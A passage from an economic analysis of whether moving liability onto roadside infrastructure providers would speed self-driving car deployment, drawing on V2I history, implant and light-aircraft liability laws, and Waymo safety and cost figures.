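Commuters might pay the second price but would not pay the first, and every corridor opens with few compatible cars. Vignon and colleagues' model predicts too little roadside investment in this situation, where cars and roadside equipment each need the other. China can make up the shortfall with public money, but that doesn't show that private companies would invest, let alone accept liability. Guidance for a separate national pilot does, however, allow recourse against infrastructure providers at fault.

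In August 2020, Michigan announced a connected corridor of about 40 miles between Detroit and Ann Arbor. It chose Cavnue, an Alphabet-backed company, to develop the project. Nearly four years later, a pilot opened on three miles of Interstate 94. Drivers there remain in control, so the pilot doesn't test whether Cavnue would take responsibility for a car that could not drive without the company's sensors.

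V2I has moved slowly for much longer. The Federal Communications Commission set aside 75 megahertz of radio spectrum for vehicle communication in 1999. The spectrum was little used for two decades, and in 2020 the commission decided to give 45 megahertz of it to Wi-Fi and similar services. In late 2016, federal regulators proposed requiring new cars to have radios for vehicle-to-vehicle messages, but they withdrew the proposal in 2023. A national plan of August 2024 aimed to equip 20 percent of the main highway network by 2028, and the government awarded nearly $60 million that year for projects in Arizona, Texas and Utah.

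Disputes over spectrum and competing radio standards account for much of the delay in connecting vehicles to roads by radio. Carmakers also had little reason to fit radios while few roads could use them. A new division of liability would not have solved either problem.

Deployment has been faster in garages and factories, but one organization usually controls access to them and benefits from the equipment immediately. A toll operator on an open road would have neither advantage at first.

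Even with willing investors, IEA would spread only as fast as builders could equip roads. Waymo must map and test in each new city, but it doesn't have to install equipment along the roads. Between Michigan's announcement in 2020 and late 2026, Waymo expanded from one metropolitan area to about 15.

### Medical implants show suppliers leaving

Evidence from other industries gives a better idea of how liability affects suppliers. In the 1980s a small American company called Vitek made jaw implants that each contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon from DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which eventually won but spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself. Suppliers of silicone faced lawsuits over breast implants at about the same time. DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials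 for permanent implants because the sales were tiny compared with the legal risk.

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied the consequences in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* Using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over the same period, they found that implant patents fell by about 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices after the liability risk rose. Patenting of the polymers did not change significantly. The harm fell on the companies that depended on the polymer suppliers, while the suppliers carried on with their main business.

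The study supports the view that fear of liability can hold back a useful technology. But it also counts against IEA's assumption about investors, because IEA would place new liability on this kind of supplier. A phone company might earn a few cents for carrying a car's messages and face a claim for millions if one arrived late. The company could leave the market, as DuPont did, and every car on the corridor would lose its link. A toll company whose whole business was the corridor would have more reason to stay.

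Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets a supplier of raw materials or components get out of an implant lawsuit early unless it also made or sold the implant, or supplied something that failed to meet the agreed specifications. The implant's manufacturer remains liable, so the act moved liability away from suppliers and towards the maker of the finished product. IEA would move it in the opposite direction.

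The comparison is limited because patents measure invention rather than products in use. Galasso and Luo's main comparison also concerns the rise in liability, so it is better evidence that fear of liability drove suppliers away than that the 1998 law brought them back. A polymer maker has little influence over how an implant performs, but a roadside operator can prevent crashes by maintaining its sensors, so shielding the operator from liability would remove more of the incentive to be careful.

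### Light aircraft show a partial recovery

American makers of small planes shipped about 17,800 aircraft in 1978 and about 930 in 1994. They blamed the drop on product liability, partly because planes stay in use for decades and a company could be sued over one it had built 30 years earlier. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most product liability claims against manufacturers once a plane with fewer than 20 seats was 18 years old. Cessna then built a new factory and started making piston planes again. By 2000 the industry shipped about 2,800 aircraft a year, three times the number in 1994 but only 16 percent of the number in 1978.

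Cessna's return is good evidence that liability relief can change a manufacturer's decision. Total sales are harder to interpret, because the strong American economy of the late 1990s would have raised them anyway. They also did not get near their old peak, which suggests that liability was only one cause of the decline. The law reduced liability for a product that manufacturers already knew how to build and sell, whereas IEA only moves liability. The product IEA is meant to help is also new, so manufacturers have no 30-year-old self-driving cars to be liable for.

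In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the law's 18-year cutoff to compare accidents among planes whose manufacturers were still liable and planes whose manufacturers no longer were. The probability of an accident fell by about 14 percent when liability ended. Owners and pilots could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, and they seem to have taken more care, for instance by flying less at night.

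That result applies poorly to robotaxis, though it is encouraging for those who want to limit manufacturers' liability. A pilot can decide not to fly in bad conditions, but passengers and pedestrians have no control over how a robotaxi drives. The people who design and maintain the system can take more care, and the relief would free them from paying.

### Technical limits, cost, permits and trust

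If liability isn't the main obstacle to deployment, Waymo's figures for California suggest what might be. The company stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its rides in the state fell during the summer. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that its cars stopped for help from remote staff 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides. In Austin, the school district documented Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses at least 25 times in one school year, sometimes after a software fix, a problem that dividing liability differently would not have fixed.

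Cost is at least as important. Waymo's cars drove nearly 48 percent of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41 percent in the second. To pay for its expansion, the company raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Few carmakers could spend that much on a business that still loses money. The expense is one argument for roadside equipment, but only on busy roads, where many cars could share its cost.

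Permits affect where companies operate. California approved Waymo's expansion in mid-August, and the area covered in its reports to the state grew from five counties to 18, though Waymo will need time to serve them all. Kothari notes that most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which impose fewer restrictions. Tesla also has its headquarters in Texas, so regulation may not be the only reason. Tesla still planned to start its Cybercab service in Miami on 10 December, even though the Benavides verdict came from a jury in that city.

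Public trust seems to matter less for robotaxis than surveys suggest. In an early 2025 survey by AAA, an American motoring association, only 13 percent of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. But Waymo's weekly rides more than doubled that year. A company needs only a minority of willing customers to fill a small fleet, though distrust could still matter if it led politicians to withdraw permits after a crash.

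Liability can't be fully separated from these factors because it affects several of them. A company that fears a huge verdict will test for longer, which raises its costs and looks like a technical delay. Its investors may also demand a higher return. But liability changed little between 2020 and 2026, while the number of robotaxi rides grew enormously. Better technology and billions of dollars of investment explain that growth more easily than liability does.

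### When faster deployment would be worth the relief

More self-driving cars are a benefit only if they are safe enough. Gopalswamy and Rathinam cite a projection that self-driving cars would save 9,600 American lives a year if they made up half of all vehicles. That figure assumes the cars are very safe, and relief from liability could make them less safe. In Dawid and colleagues' model, stricter liability produces safer cars but fewer buyers.

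Waymo reports that, over 271 million miles up to June 2026, its vehicles had 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller difference, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted all crashes that drivers would have to report to police. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes overall but more in Austin.

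Waymo's figures make it possible to estimate how much safety would be worth giving up for speed. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on its benchmark, and its own cars have 0.67, so each million miles avoids 3.1 of them if a robotaxi mile replaces a human one. Relief that increased robotaxi driving by 10 percent would leave the number of avoided crashes unchanged if the cars' crash rate rose to:

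3.77 − (3.1 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 0.95

That is 42 percent worse than today. The last column of this table instead assumes that only miles with a passenger replace human driving, using the 52 percent share from California.

| Increase in robotaxi miles | Rise in crash rate that cancels the gain | Same, if only passenger miles replace human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 18% |
| 100% | 231% | 97% |

The case for relief therefore depends heavily on how much it would speed deployment. If relief doubled the number of miles self-driving cars travel, the cars could become considerably less safe and the public would still be safer overall. If it added only a tenth, a modest decline in the cars' safety would cancel the gain. Nobody has measured the speed-up, and Waymo's growth without relief suggests it may be small for robotaxi companies.

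Even a net gain in safety could leave some people worse off. If a legislature reduced total liability by capping damages, someone injured by a robotaxi might have to pay costs that a human driver's insurer would have covered. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo also found that new medical-device patents fell in American states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, apparently because doctors with less to fear from lawsuits had less reason to buy safer devices. Limiting carmakers' liability might likewise give them less reason to buy better radar.
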